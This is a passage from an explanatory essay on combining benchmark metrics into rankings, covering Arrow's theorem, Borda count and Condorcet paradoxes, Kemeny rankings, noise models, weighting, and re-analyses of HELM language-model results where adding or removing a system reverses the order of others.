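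5. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller one. Repeating the argument leaves a single metric, which is a dictator.

Munda (2011), in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, reports that Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the theorem to decisions with several criteria. If only the order of the alternatives on each criterion counts, each criterion can be treated as a ballot. They also defended independence on practical grounds, arguing that the full list of alternatives is usually very long and nobody identifies all of them, so the result shouldn't depend on which ones people overlooked. The same applies to benchmarks, since none includes every model.

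For metrics, unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to give up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selfish people share a pie, so a rule for them needn't handle anyone who prefers a smaller slice. Gordienko and colleagues argue that metrics also behave in partly predictable ways, with well-known trade-offs between them. One pattern they study is single-peakedness, which means that the systems can be placed in a line such that every metric has one favourite and ranks systems lower the further they are from it on either side.

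The example table has this single-peaked pattern when the systems are lined up as A, B, C, D. The quality metrics peak at A, while time and cost peak at B and fall toward A on one side and through C to D on the other. With single-peaked ballots and an odd number of metrics, pairwise majority always produces a ranking, and removing a system never changes the order of the others. Here the ranking is A, B, C, D, and A stays above B if C is removed. But a new system or metric may not fit the line, so someone has to check the pattern again whenever the table changes.

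### One removal can reverse the whole ranking

In *Voting Procedures*, Brams and Fishburn describe a case in which more than one pair changes places. Suppose seven metrics rank four systems as follows.

| Number of metrics | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | Z, Y, X, W |
| 2 | Y, X, W, Z |
| 2 | X, W, Z, Y |

The Borda totals are X 13, Y 12, Z 11 and W 6. Without W, they are Z 8, Y 7 and X 6, which reverses the order of the other three. W did worse than X on all seven metrics, yet removing it takes X from first place to last. This happens because W ranks directly below X on every metric. When X beats Y or Z, W is between them and adds a point to X's lead, but when X loses to either, W is below both and adds nothing to the gap.

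Peter Fishburn proved in 1981 that, for any field of three or more systems and any points that fall from each place to the next, there are ballots on which removing the last-placed system reverses the order of all the others. Removing the first-placed system from the same ballots also reverses the order of the rest. This holds even if the smaller field uses a different list of points, so recalibrating the points after a withdrawal doesn't help. The Borda count's protection against unanimous losers doesn't apply, because the last-placed system is last overall but not on every metric.

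The mathematician Donald Saari extended the result in 1982. He showed that for any ranking of the full field, and any ranking of the systems left after any one system is removed, some set of ballots produces both. In an earlier construction by Fishburn, the Borda winner comes last in every smaller field that includes it, except in one head-to-head comparison.

These proofs show that such ballots exist, but not how often real metrics produce them. They also give no reason to prefer another list of points. Brams and Fishburn cite Saari's proof that every paradox possible under the Borda count is also possible under all other positional rules, while the others allow further paradoxes. Brams and Fishburn also report that, with a large number of random ballots, the Borda count is the positional rule most likely to keep the same winner when a randomly chosen loser drops out.

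### No list of points always elects the Condorcet winner

In the example table, the Borda count puts B ahead of A, the Condorcet winner. Geometric points with p above 2 would put A first, but no positional rule puts the Condorcet winner first for the following seven ballots.

| Number of metrics | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 1 | Y, X, Z |
| 1 | Z, X, Y |

X beats each rival by four metrics to three. X places first on three metrics, second on two and third on two. Y places first on three, second on three and third on one. Y's total therefore exceeds X's by the difference between the points for second and third place, so every positional rule that gives more points for second place than for third ranks Y above X.

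Plurality gives second and third place the same points, so X and Y tie. Plurality fails as well in an example that Condorcet published in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods reproduces. Of the 81 ballots ranking three candidates, the Condorcet winner is first on 31 and second on 39, while a rival is first on 39 and second on 31. Each is last on the remaining 11 ballots. The Condorcet winner can therefore outscore the rival only if second place earns more points than first.

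*Paradoxes of Voting* (Fishburn, 1974) proves, according to the encyclopedia, that for any n ≥ 3 candidates there are ballots on which at least n − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every positional rule. For example, in a field of twenty systems, the one that beats every other one-on-one could rank nineteenth.

A Condorcet winner can't come last under the Borda count. With m ballots and n systems, it beats each of its n − 1 rivals on more than m/2 ballots and gets a point each time, so its total is more than m(n − 1)/2. That is the average total, so some other system must be below average. In the example, the average is 7.5 and A has 11.

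The argument also works in reverse, so a system that loses to every other by pairwise majority always has a below-average total and never comes first. Brams and Fishburn credit Smith with the proof that no positional rule except Borda's guarantees that the Condorcet winner never comes last. Plurality fails on the example that Borda gave the French Academy, where the candidate with the fewest first places, 6 out of 21, beats both rivals by 13 votes to 8.

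### Whether the third system is really irrelevant

Defenders of the Borda count reply that C's position gives information about A and B. Kondratev and colleagues illustrate how a third competitor can affect the order of two others with the women's pursuit in the 2014/15 Biathlon World Cup. Kaisa Mäkäräinen won with 348 points to Darya Domracheva's 347. Four years later, officials disqualified Ekaterina Glazyrina, who had come tenth in one race. That moved Domracheva from 13th to 12th in that race, which gave her 348 points and put her ahead on the tie-break, the number of races won.

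Mäkäräinen had beaten Glazyrina in all seven races, while Domracheva had lost to her in one, so this is less absurd than it looks. Kondratev and colleagues describe Glazyrina as a "measuring stick" that showed Mäkäräinen to be slightly better, and removing Glazyrina's results removes that evidence.

Maskin makes this reply precise. Suppose systems X, Y and Z get values on a metric, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. If Z ranks between X and Y, the gap between X and Y is the full range of the three values, whereas if Z ranks above or below both, the gap is only part of that range. A system ranked between two others is therefore evidence of a larger gap between them. Maskin shows that the rankings support no other inference about the size of the gap unless more is known about how the values are distributed.

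He also argues that independence is stronger than necessary for its main purpose, which is to stop spoilers, candidates who change the winner by splitting a rival's support. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. The Borda count puts Kasich ahead of Trump by 135 points to 115 for every 100 voters. If Rubio's supporters moved him from first place to last, the gap would still be 20 points, because neither ranking puts him between Kasich and Trump.

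This argument is good when only rankings are available. Maskin defends using rankings by arguing that nobody can verify how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. But differences in running time can be measured with a stopwatch. B takes 0.8 seconds and A takes 2.0, so the gap is 1.2 seconds whether or not C is included.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the systems in advance is also doubtful. If C's developer enters four more versions, all between B and A on time and cost, B's lead over A on each of these metrics grows from two places to six, but the gaps in seconds and dollars stay the same. The reply is strongest for metrics that are only rankings, such as a panel's order of preference.

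For other metrics, one can avoid Arrow's theorem by using their values, since the theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Accuracy and dollars have no common unit either, but a single user can choose an exchange rate. Suppose a user cares only about accuracy and cost and would pay 50 cents for each extra percentage point of accuracy. A's two extra points are worth 1 dollar but cost 4 dollars more, so B is better for this user whatever happens to C. The user has to fix the exchange rate in advance, because rescaling by the best and worst systems would make the comparison depend on the other systems again.

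### Pairwise majority and its cycles

Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce cycles. On the formal logic questions of MMLU, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, which beats GPT-3.5, which beats GPT-4. If the models are compared two at a time and the loser is eliminated, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. GPT-3.5 wins if GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 are compared first, while GPT-4 wins if the first comparison is between Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

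The same three ballots show that reversals can also occur under rules other than the Borda count. Almost every common rule follows the majority when only two models compete. Suppose such a rule ranks GPT-4 first among the three. If Qwen1.5 is removed, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. The same thing can happen to whichever model the rule ranks first, and if the rule declares a three-way tie, removing any model breaks the tie.

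Some rules follow the majority results whenever these form a ranking. Apart from ties, removing a system can reverse the order of two others under these rules only if the majority results contain a cycle. The Borda count allows such reversals even without a cycle, as the example table shows. This favors pairwise majority when readers mainly want to know which of two systems is better.

Another option is to accept less than a full ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses rules under which ties needn't carry over, so A can tie with both B and C even though B ranks above C. Allan Gibbard proved that if Arrow's other conditions hold, every such rule has a group of voters who decide the result whenever they all agree, and each of them can veto any result they oppose. If every metric in the example has a veto, the result orders only the four pairs on which all the metrics agree,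 and A ties with both B and C. This summarizes the table accurately but leaves open whether to choose A or B.

A further objection from Saari applies even when there is a Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's example of 81 ballots, X is the Condorcet winner, Y is the Borda winner and Z is the third candidate. Saari divides these ballots into groups.

| Group | Ballots | X above Y | Y above X |
|---|---|---|---|
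| First cycle | 10 each of X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y | 20 | 10 |
| Second cycle | 1 each of X, Z, Y; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z | 1 | 2 |
| Remainder | 20 of X, Y, Z and 28 of Y, X, Z | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 81 | 41 | 40 |

Within each cycle, every candidate is first, second and last equally often. Saari concludes that these ballots cancel out and that the remaining ballots should decide, which makes Y the winner. The Borda count also elects Y, since a cycle gives all three candidates the same number of points. X's one-vote majority comes entirely from the first cycle.

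How convincing this is for metrics depends on what the ranking is for. Some readers of a public leaderboard are choosing among all three systems, and they can reasonably treat the first 30 metrics as a tie. Others can't use Z, perhaps because it is too expensive, and they have no reason to ignore those metrics, since 20 of them rank X above Y.

### Trade-offs of the Kemeny ranking

The Kemeny ranking follows the majority results when they contain no cycles and resolves any cycles by compromise. One can find it by counting the pairwise votes that support each order and choosing the order with the most, instead of counting disagreements. Munda does this for another of Condorcet's examples, with 60 indicators and three systems. X beats Y by 33 to 27, Y beats Z by 42 to 18, and Z beats X by 35 to 25.

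| Order | Support |
|---|---|
| Y, Z, X | 42 + 27 + 35 = 104 |
| X, Y, Z | 33 + 25 + 42 = 100 |
| Y, X, Z | 27 + 42 + 25 = 94 |
| Z, X, Y | 35 + 18 + 33 = 86 |
| Z, Y, X | 18 + 35 + 27 = 80 |
| X, Z, Y | 25 + 33 + 18 = 76 |

The best order is Y, Z, X, which contradicts only the narrowest majority, that of X over Y. The Borda count also puts Y first, with 69 points, but ranks X second with 58 and Z last with 53.

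Removing the first or last system from a Kemeny ranking doesn't change the order of the others, a property Young called local stability, but removing one from the middle can. Here, removing Z moves X above Y. Dropping the weakest entries from a leaderboard would therefore leave the rest in order, but dropping one from the middle might not.

Finding the Kemeny ranking by checking every possible order is easy for a shortlist of six systems, which has 720 orders, but impractical for a leaderboard of twenty, which has about 2.4 quintillion. With few metrics, the result may also be a tie. Three orders fit the formal logic ballots equally well, so the Kemeny ranking, like the Borda count, doesn't separate the three language models.

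Saari and Vincent Merlin object that Kemeny's rule achieves its stability by weakening the assumption that every voter has consistent preferences. Munda replies that it is often unrealistic to require this consistency of indicators. Suppose an analyst treats accuracies less than 0.03 apart as equal. Then 0.90 ties with 0.88, and 0.88 ties with 0.86, but 0.90 beats 0.86. This answers the objection for noisy metrics with such a threshold, but not for exact quantities such as price, which always put the systems in a consistent order.

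The loss of consistency when ballots are pooled is harder to dismiss. Suppose ten quality metrics give the order X, Y, Z four times, Y, Z, X three times and Z, X, Y three times. Five efficiency metrics give X, Z, Y three times and Z, X, Y twice. The Kemeny ranking puts X first on quality and first on efficiency. On all fifteen metrics together, Z beats both rivals by eight to seven, so Z comes first. The Borda count puts X first in all three rankings. Benchmark maintainers who publish category rankings beside an overall one would have to explain the Kemeny result to readers. Those who publish only the overall ranking may care more about what happens when a system is removed.

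## Statistical arguments about ranks, magnitudes and overlapping metrics

The Borda count, pairwise majority and the Kemeny ranking all use only the order each metric gives and ignore the values behind it. Whether to discard these values depends on how much we trust them, and on whether we can compare a difference on one metric with a difference on another.

### Changes of scale and extreme values

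A metric's ballot depends only on the order of its scores, so a change of scale that preserves the order leaves every Borda total the same. Examples include taking the logarithm of running time or replacing accuracy with the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Averages are more sensitive to changes of scale. In a simulation by Colombo and colleagues, doubling the scores on one task produced an error of more than 90% in the order by averages and had no effect on the orders based on ranks.

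One result can often be expressed on several reasonable scales. A's accuracy of 0.90 is only 2 percentage points above B's 0.88, but B makes 20% more mistakes than A. In an average, this difference can count as small or large depending on the scale, whereas in a Borda count it is one place on either scale.

Ranks also limit the influence of any single metric. With four systems, one metric can put at most 3 points between two of them, however bad the worst result is. Kondratev and colleagues give this as a reason sports use places even though a stopwatch gives exact times. Milliseconds may separate first from second, while an athlete who failed in one race would lose more time than they could win back in all their other races. Wind and heat also make times from different races hard to compare. Benchmarks have the same problems when a run times out or when datasets differ in difficulty.

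Sometimes, though, the extreme value is the important one. In *Step 6*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) discuss the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board uses to watch for financial crises, including the price of insuring government debt against default. This price averaged 574 across countries and dates but reached 12,447. They warn against removing such outliers, because the board's purpose is to find them. A Borda count would keep the country with 12,447 in the data but rank it only one place below the next-worst, as if its price had been only slightly higher.

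### Small differences and measurement error

On accuracy, A's lead of 0.02 over B is worth one point, and so is B's lead of 0.13 over C. If B weren't in the table, A's lead of 0.15 over C would also be worth one point.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Suppose the true accuracies of A and B are 0.90 and 0.88, and each system answers its own random sample of 500 questions. B would then come out ahead in about one test in six. Such a swap moves one point from A to B, so B's lead would grow from 1 point to 3. A small error like this would change an average only slightly.

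One remedy is to count small differences as ties, as in the earlier example of a 0.03 threshold for accuracy. Munda also describes a version with two thresholds, which adds a zone of hesitation between a tie and a clear preference. If we apply the 0.03 threshold to all three quality metrics, A and B share the points for first and second place on each. B's total rises to 13.5 and A's falls to 9.5. All of A's leads over B on quality are this small, so the threshold matters more here than the choice between Borda and pairwise majority.

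Giving each system half a point is a crude way to express doubt. If the measured gap is about as large as its standard error, as it would be with 500 questions, and we had no prior reason to favour either system, there is a roughly 84% probability that A is really better. We could then give A 0.84 points and B 0.16. This uses the magnitudes to judge how certain the order is, without comparing seconds with dollars.

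Random errors also matter less when there are many ballots. Two equally good systems each win about half the tasks, so neither gains much on the other, while a better system's lead keeps growing as tasks are added. Noise in individual rankings is therefore less of a problem for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks than for a table with five metrics.

### Score averaging and compensation between metrics

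The main argument for averaging is that people usually care how much better one system is than another. If they decide in advance how much a gain on one metric is worth relative to a gain on another, an average reflects these differences regardless of which other systems are in the table.

Averaging also requires deciding how far a strength on one metric should make up for a weakness on another. The arithmetic mean allows complete compensation, so a gain of one unit on one metric always cancels a loss of one unit on another. The geometric mean multiplies the n values and takes the nth root, which penalizes uneven results. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna illustrate the difference with the example of a monkey choosing lunch. The last column adds a Borda count with safety and taste as the two ballots.

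| Option | Safety | Taste | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but dull | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Tasty but dangerous | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Middling on both | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean puts the middling lunch last, the geometric mean puts it first, and the Borda count ties all three lunches. The Borda count also lets a gain on one metric fully compensate for a loss on another, but it measures both in places instead of units, so one place gained on taste cancels one place lost on safety. Munda calls it fully compensatory for this reason and considers such trade-offs undesirable in many indices. In a sustainability index, for example, economic growth could make up for any amount of environmental damage.

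A given improvement also raises the geometric mean most where a system is weakest. In another example from the slides, a country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. Adding one point to either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean from 6.7 to 7.0. The geometric mean starts at 4.9 and rises to 5.1 if the point goes to water, but to 5.9 if it goes to sanitation. The European Skills Index uses both means, with arithmetic averages within each dimension and a geometric average across dimensions.

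Another advantage of the geometric mean, for positive values, is that units don't matter, because switching from seconds to minutes multiplies every system's result by the same factor. If we use the inverse of error, time and cost, so that higher is always better, A's geometric mean is 71% of B's in any units, with or without C and D. But the choice of scale still matters. If we replace the inverse of calibration error with 1 minus the error, the figure becomes 67%. A single zero also reduces the mean to zero.

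Some newer methods for combining values also involve arbitrary choices. Akshay, Abedi and colleagues (2023), in *MLcps*, draw a classifier's metrics as rays from a common centre, join the ends and use the area of the resulting polygon as the classifier's score. They found that models with a high score mostly did consistently well across the metrics, and that the top model on training data stayed on top on test data. All metrics should be on the same scale, as with any average. The order of the rays also affects the area, which depends on the products of neighbouring values. A model that scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on four metrics, in that order, has an area of 1.125, but the area is 1 if the high and low values alternate.

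### Rescaled averages depend on the field too

Without exchange rates between the metrics, the usual solution is to rescale each one so that the worst system scores 0 and the best scores 1. The next table shows the results for A and B when they are compared alongside different sets of systems.

| Systems compared | Rescaled average of A | Rescaled average of B | Borda total of A | Borda total of B |
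|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.76 | 0.95 | 11 | 12 |
| A, B, D | 0.76 | 0.95 | 8 | 7 |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.93 | 6 | 7 |
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 |

Removing C from the full table reverses the Borda order of A and B but doesn't change their averages, because C isn't the best or worst on any metric. Removing D as well leaves A ahead in the Borda count and moves A ahead of B in the averages. D was worst on every metric, so it set the bottom of every scale. B's accuracy of 0.88 becomes 0.9 on the original scale from 0.70 to 0.90, but 0 once D is removed and the scale runs from 0.88 to 0.90.

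When only two systems are left, rescaling gives 1 to the better and 0 to the worse on every metric, however close they are. The average then contains no information about magnitudes and is equivalent to a Borda count. The Borda count is sensitive to systems that come between two others, while rescaled averages are sensitive to systems at the extremes.

Fixed limits remove this dependence. Suppose we leave accuracy as it is, subtract calibration error from 1, and score time and cost on a straight line from 1 at zero to 0 at 10 seconds or 10 dollars. B then averages 0.87 and A 0.78, whichever other systems are included. But with limits of 1,000 seconds and 1,000 dollars, A leads by 0.934 to 0.927. The limits determine how much a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another, so someone still has to justify them. This may be easy for an organisation with a real budget and deadline, but it is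 much harder for a public leaderboard with many kinds of user.

### Points as estimates of hidden values

Suppose we know only the order on each metric but want the system with the highest total value. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, and Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, independently worked out how many points each place should then be worth. They write about voters who privately assign a value to each option and report only a ranking. In terms of metrics, the argument goes as follows:

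1. A system's expected total is the sum of its expected values on the separate metrics.
2. Assume that nothing distinguishes the systems in advance and that the values on one metric are independent of those on the others. A system's place on a metric is then all that the ballots reveal about its value there.
3. The best points for a place are therefore the expected value of whichever system finishes in that place. Adding them up gives each system's expected total, so no other rule based on rankings does better on average.

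If four values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, their expected values from first to last are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which are equally spaced, as Borda points are. This is because the four values divide the range into five gaps, each with an expected length of 1/5. The gaps have the same expected length because they correspond to the arcs between five random points on a circle, which are alike on average. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives the range from 0 to 1 with the other four points as the random values.

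Other distributions give unequal steps. If most systems are poor and a few are excellent, the best ones are far apart and the steps should be larger near the top. If most score close to the maximum and a few score much lower, as on a nearly solved benchmark, the steps should be larger near the bottom. The next table shows the optimal points for four systems, rescaled so that first place is worth 3 and last place 0.

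| How values are spread | Points from first to last | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Bell curve | 3, 1.93, 1.07, 0 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Mostly low, with a long upper tail (exponential) | 3, 1.36, 0.55, 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Mostly high, with a long lower tail (exponential reversed) | 3, 2.45, 1.64, 0 | 12.3 | 13.4 |

A overtakes B only when the step from second place to first is worth more than twice the step from third to second. Under an exponential distribution it is worth exactly twice as much, so A and B tie. B can therefore keep its lead when the steps are somewhat unequal, but could lose it if a few outstanding systems dominated each metric.

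The best scoring rule depends on the goal as well as the distribution. Apesteguia and colleagues also considered judging an option by its lowest value, or by its highest. The best rules for these goals are only approximately positional. For evenly spread values and four systems, their formulas give 3, 2.67, 2 and 0 points when the lowest value counts, and 3, 1, 0.33 and 0 when the highest counts. B wins 14 to 13 with the first set of points, and A wins 9.7 to 9 with the second. So evenly spread values favour the Borda count only if the aim is a high total.

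If past results include the measured values, one can calculate the points from them. Kondratev and colleagues did this for the men's 100 metres in the 2015 Diamond League. Over six races, the winner was on average 0.28 seconds behind the world record, the runner-up 0.38 and the eighth-placed runner 0.63. On a scale from 100 to 0, the points for the eight places were 100, 73, 59, 49, 42, 27, 11 and 0. Borda points on this scale would be 100, 86, 71, 57, 43, 29, 14 and 0. The two match well in the lower half, but the winners were further ahead than Borda's equal steps imply.

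Kondratev and colleagues expect the Borda count to suit elite sprinting because all the runners are close to the limit of human ability. Their times therefore fall in a narrow slice of the distribution, and any smooth distribution is nearly flat over a narrow enough slice. In golf, by contrast, the scores are far apart among the first few players and among the last few, but close together in the middle of the field.

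Borda points also have an interpretation that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. If the systems in the table are a random sample from a large population, a system's percentile on each metric is the share of that population it beats. Percentiles are always evenly spread, so the expected percentile falls by equal steps from first place to last. The Borda count is therefore the best way to rank systems by their average percentile, if the assumptions of the theorem hold. A user may not want such a ranking, since a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile may save a lot of money on one metric and almost nothing on another.

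The assumptions are strong, and Boutilier and colleagues themselves call this model unrealistic. They propose learning the points from samples of real values instead, although the Borda count still lost very little compared with the best choice in their tests on simulated and real data. Their version of the theorem allows one voter's values for different options to be correlated, whereas Apesteguia and colleagues require them to be independent. Neither version allows correlations between voters, which is the main problem for metrics. A's first place on accuracy is also evidence about its likely accuracy under perturbation, so treating each ballot separately misses information.

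Weaker assumptions may be enough when there are many ballots. Pivato (2016) proved in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* that the Borda count very probably selects the option with the highest total value if there are many voters and their values have certain statistical regularities. Boutilier and colleagues showed that without any assumptions about the values, even the best rule can select an option whose total is lower than the highest by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

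The theorem supports the Borda count most strongly when the values are missing or aren't comparable between ballots.

### Noisy copies of one true ranking

Another statistical approach assumes that there is one true order and that each ballot is an imperfect copy of it. In the Mallows model, as *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) defines it, the probability of a ballot is

P(ballot) = (1/Z) × e^(−βd),

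where d is the number of pairs that the ballot orders differently from the true ranking, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional wrong pair multiplies the probability by e^(−β), so a larger β means more reliable ballots.

If the ballots are independent, we multiply their probabilities, and the product depends on the total number of wrong pairs. The most likely true order is therefore the one with the fewest total disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. In the example, it has one fewer disagreement than the Borda order. If each wrong pair divides a ballot's probability by three, the Kemeny ranking is three times as likely as the Borda order to be the true one.

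The system at the top of the most likely order isn't always the one most likely to be best. To find how likely a system is to be best, we add up the probabilities of every order that puts it first. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. This happens when the ballots are only slightly better than chance. The orders that put system A first then include every arrangement of the other systems with almost equal probability, so the results among the others cancel out. This leaves the number of times A beats a rival, which is its Borda total.

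We can calculate this for the example, assuming that all orders are equally likely before we see the ballots. If each metric has a 75% chance of correctly ordering two systems that are adjacent in the true ranking, A is 2.3 times as likely as B to be the best system. At 53%, B is about 8% more likely than A. The two are equally likely at about 59%. Under this model, the choice between the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner depends on how reliable the metrics are.

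The rules also differ in how many ballots they need to recover the true order. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah studied this under the Mallows model. For rules, including Kemeny's, that follow the pairwise majorities whenever these form a ranking, the number of ballots needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. It grows polynomially for the Borda count and exponentially for plurality.

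In practice, the Borda count's speed may make up for this. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) notes that, with complete ballots, the Borda count very probably finds the true order and takes little more time than reading and sorting the data. When ballots list only the top few places, it needs more ballots to order the lower-ranked candidates correctly, because those candidates seldom appear. A leaderboard that collects only the best results on each task would have the same problem.

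Neither rule is the best estimator in general. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, showed that every scoring rule, in a broad sense that includes more than positional rules, is the best estimator under some model of errors. In one such model for the Borda count, a ballot becomes twice as likely with each place that the truly best system moves up. In the model for plurality, the best system is more likely than the others to come first, but when it doesn't, its position carries no information. The statistical argument for either rule therefore depends on which errors are realistic.

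All of these models assume that disagreements are mistakes, an assumption that doesn't suit metrics like time and cost. If the true order were A, B, C, D and each wrongly ordered pair made a ballot a third as likely, a given metric would produce B, C, A, D about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, time and cost would both produce that order about once in 660 cases. It is much more plausible that A is slow and expensive because it is accurate.

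### Overlapping metrics

Adding two more accuracy measures to the example table puts A ahead of B. In general, with q quality metrics that give the order A, B, C, D and the table's time and dollar metrics, A scores 3q + 2 and B scores 2q + 6. They tie when q is 4, and A leads when q is larger.

With q accuracy metrics and c cost metrics, A scores 3q + c and B scores 2q + 3c, so A leads when q is more than twice c. Pairwise majority is no safer, because it puts A ahead as soon as q exceeds c. Rescaled averages are harder to shift in this case. B is almost as accurate as A, so each additional copy of the accuracy column gains A only a tenth of a point, and A needs ten more copies to overtake B, compared with two under the Borda count. Duplicating a metric with a large gap would shift the average much more.

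Whether to count similar metrics separately depends on why they agree. If they are independent tests of the same ability, each one reduces the influence of chance, and their agreement is real evidence. Metrics calculated from the same answers share most of their errors. Three measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.15 independent ones, so giving them three full votes overstates the evidence.

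Builders of composite indices disagree about how much overlap is desirable. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna recommend averaging only indicators that are reasonably well correlated (0.4 to 0.8), because an average of unrelated or opposed quantities is hard to interpret. They present ranking methods as suitable for indicators that conflict. Munda assumes that indicators aren't redundant, so each should get its own vote. Performance tables often combine overlapping metrics, such as several near-copies of accuracy, with a conflicting one, such as price.

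Two metrics can be correlated without either being redundant. Accuracy and accuracy under perturbation might agree for the current systems and diverge for the next one. Dropping the second metric would hide that difference, so it is safer to keep both and give each a smaller weight.

### Weights

The weighted Borda count multiplies each ballot by a weight w before adding:

Weighted Borda(x) = sum over all ballots j of w_j × (n − rank of x on ballot j).

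With equal weights, a weighted Borda count gives the usual Borda order. Counting a metric twice is the same as doubling its weight, so selecting the metrics also sets weights, even if none appear in the formula.

Weights can decide the result. In an example from Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, each of six indicators ranks three alternatives in a different order, so the alternatives tie when the indicators have equal weights. With weights between 0.05 and 0.30, their totals are 1.15, 0.85 and 0.70. Munda defends unequal weights partly because they break such ties. Doubling the weight of accuracy would also break the tie between the three language models on the formal logic questions, giving GPT-4 5 points, Qwen1.5 4 and GPT-3.5 3.

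Munda argues that, in a method that allows compensation, a weight is a rate of exchange between metrics. People tend to set weights according to each metric's importance instead. If cost has a weight of 0.3 and accuracy 0.1, one place on cost makes up for three places on accuracy. Choosing such a weight well requires knowing how much a place is worth, which changes whenever a system enters or leaves the comparison. For those who want weights to express importance, Munda recommends rules based on pairwise majority.

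The best argument for equal weights is that they leave less room for tuning. A developer who can choose the weights after seeing the results can often find some that favour a particular system. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and readers can check the total by hand. They may be a reasonable estimate when nobody knows which metrics are more reliable.

When some metrics are known to be more reliable than others, weighting them all equally wastes that information. In the Mallows model, if each metric has its own β, the most likely order is a Kemeny ranking in which each metric's disagreements are multiplied by its β. A metric that orders neighbours correctly 75% of the time should get 2.7 times the weight of one that does so 60% of the time. There are also good reasons to weight metrics unequally that are unrelated to reliability. A company that runs a model millions of times a day cares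 more about cost than a researcher who runs it once, so no single set of weights is right for both.

Even well-chosen weights may not have the effect that users expect. Lederer's *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* considers two exactly opposite rankings with weights of 51% and 49%. Most common rules return the first ranking. With four systems, the Borda totals are 1.53, 1.51, 1.49 and 1.47, so the combined ranking is identical to the first even though the weights are nearly equal.

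Lederer proposes that a ranking with 49% of the weight should prevail on about 49% of the pairs, rounded down. If the ranking A, B, C, D has 51% of the weight and D, C, B, A has 49%, the order A, D, B, C meets this condition, because it agrees with the first ranking on four pairs and with the second on two. One of Lederer's rules produces such orders by repeatedly selecting the system with the highest Borda total and then reducing the weight of the rankings that supported it most. This suits a list of hotels, where a traveller wants to see some cheap ones and some good ones near the top, but it suits a leaderboard less well, because readers would take D's second place to mean that D is better than B.

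A leaderboard can avoid defending a single set of weights by reporting the range of weights over which each lead holds. If the quality metrics together have a share W of the total weight, A scores 1 + 2W and B scores 3 − W. B therefore leads when W is below two-thirds, which includes the case of equal weights, where W is 60%.

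## Re-analyses of published results: how often the order changes with the field

The proofs show that adding or removing a system can reverse the order of two others under the Borda count, and that pairwise majority can produce cycles. They don't show how often either happens with real metrics. To find out, several researchers took published tables of results, changed the set of systems or metrics, and ranked the systems again.

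### Searching for at least one failure

Gordienko and colleagues used results from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a framework that records several metrics for each model. Its MMLU results cover 23 language models on 57 subjects, with a separate table for each subject.

One of their examples comes from high school world history. They ordered the 15 most accurate models by average rank on accuracy, response time and output length, which is a Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, and Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each moved up one place.

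Llama 2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so it added a point to GPT-3.5's advantage on time. It came below both on accuracy, so length was the only other metric on which it could separate them. Llama 2 therefore changed the gap between the two models by at most 2 points, so Claude's original lead was at most 2 points out of a possible 42. These models were almost tied, despite the drop from third to fifth.

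Gordienko and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed places.

They also looked for majority cycles in every combination of three models and three of six metrics, and found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. With 22 models, each subject has 20 × 1,540 = 30,800 such combinations. Even if only one in ten thousand produced a cycle, an average subject would have about three. Both counts come from searches for at least one case per subject, so they show that these failures exist in most subjects but not how common they are.

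### How common cycles are in fixed comparisons

To measure that, Gordienko and colleagues fixed the comparisons in advance. They chose 23 sets of models that people might compare, such as models from one company, and drew 60 more at random. Most sets had three to five models, and the largest had nine. They paired each set with all 42 ways of choosing three to six metrics from four versions of accuracy, plus time and length. The versions of accuracy differ only in how closely an answer must match the expected text. Across the 57 subjects, this gave 198,702 sets of ballots.

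Pairwise majority produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random ballots of the same sizes. Cycles count as inconsistent, and so do cases where X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X beats Z, which can happen when the number of metrics is even.

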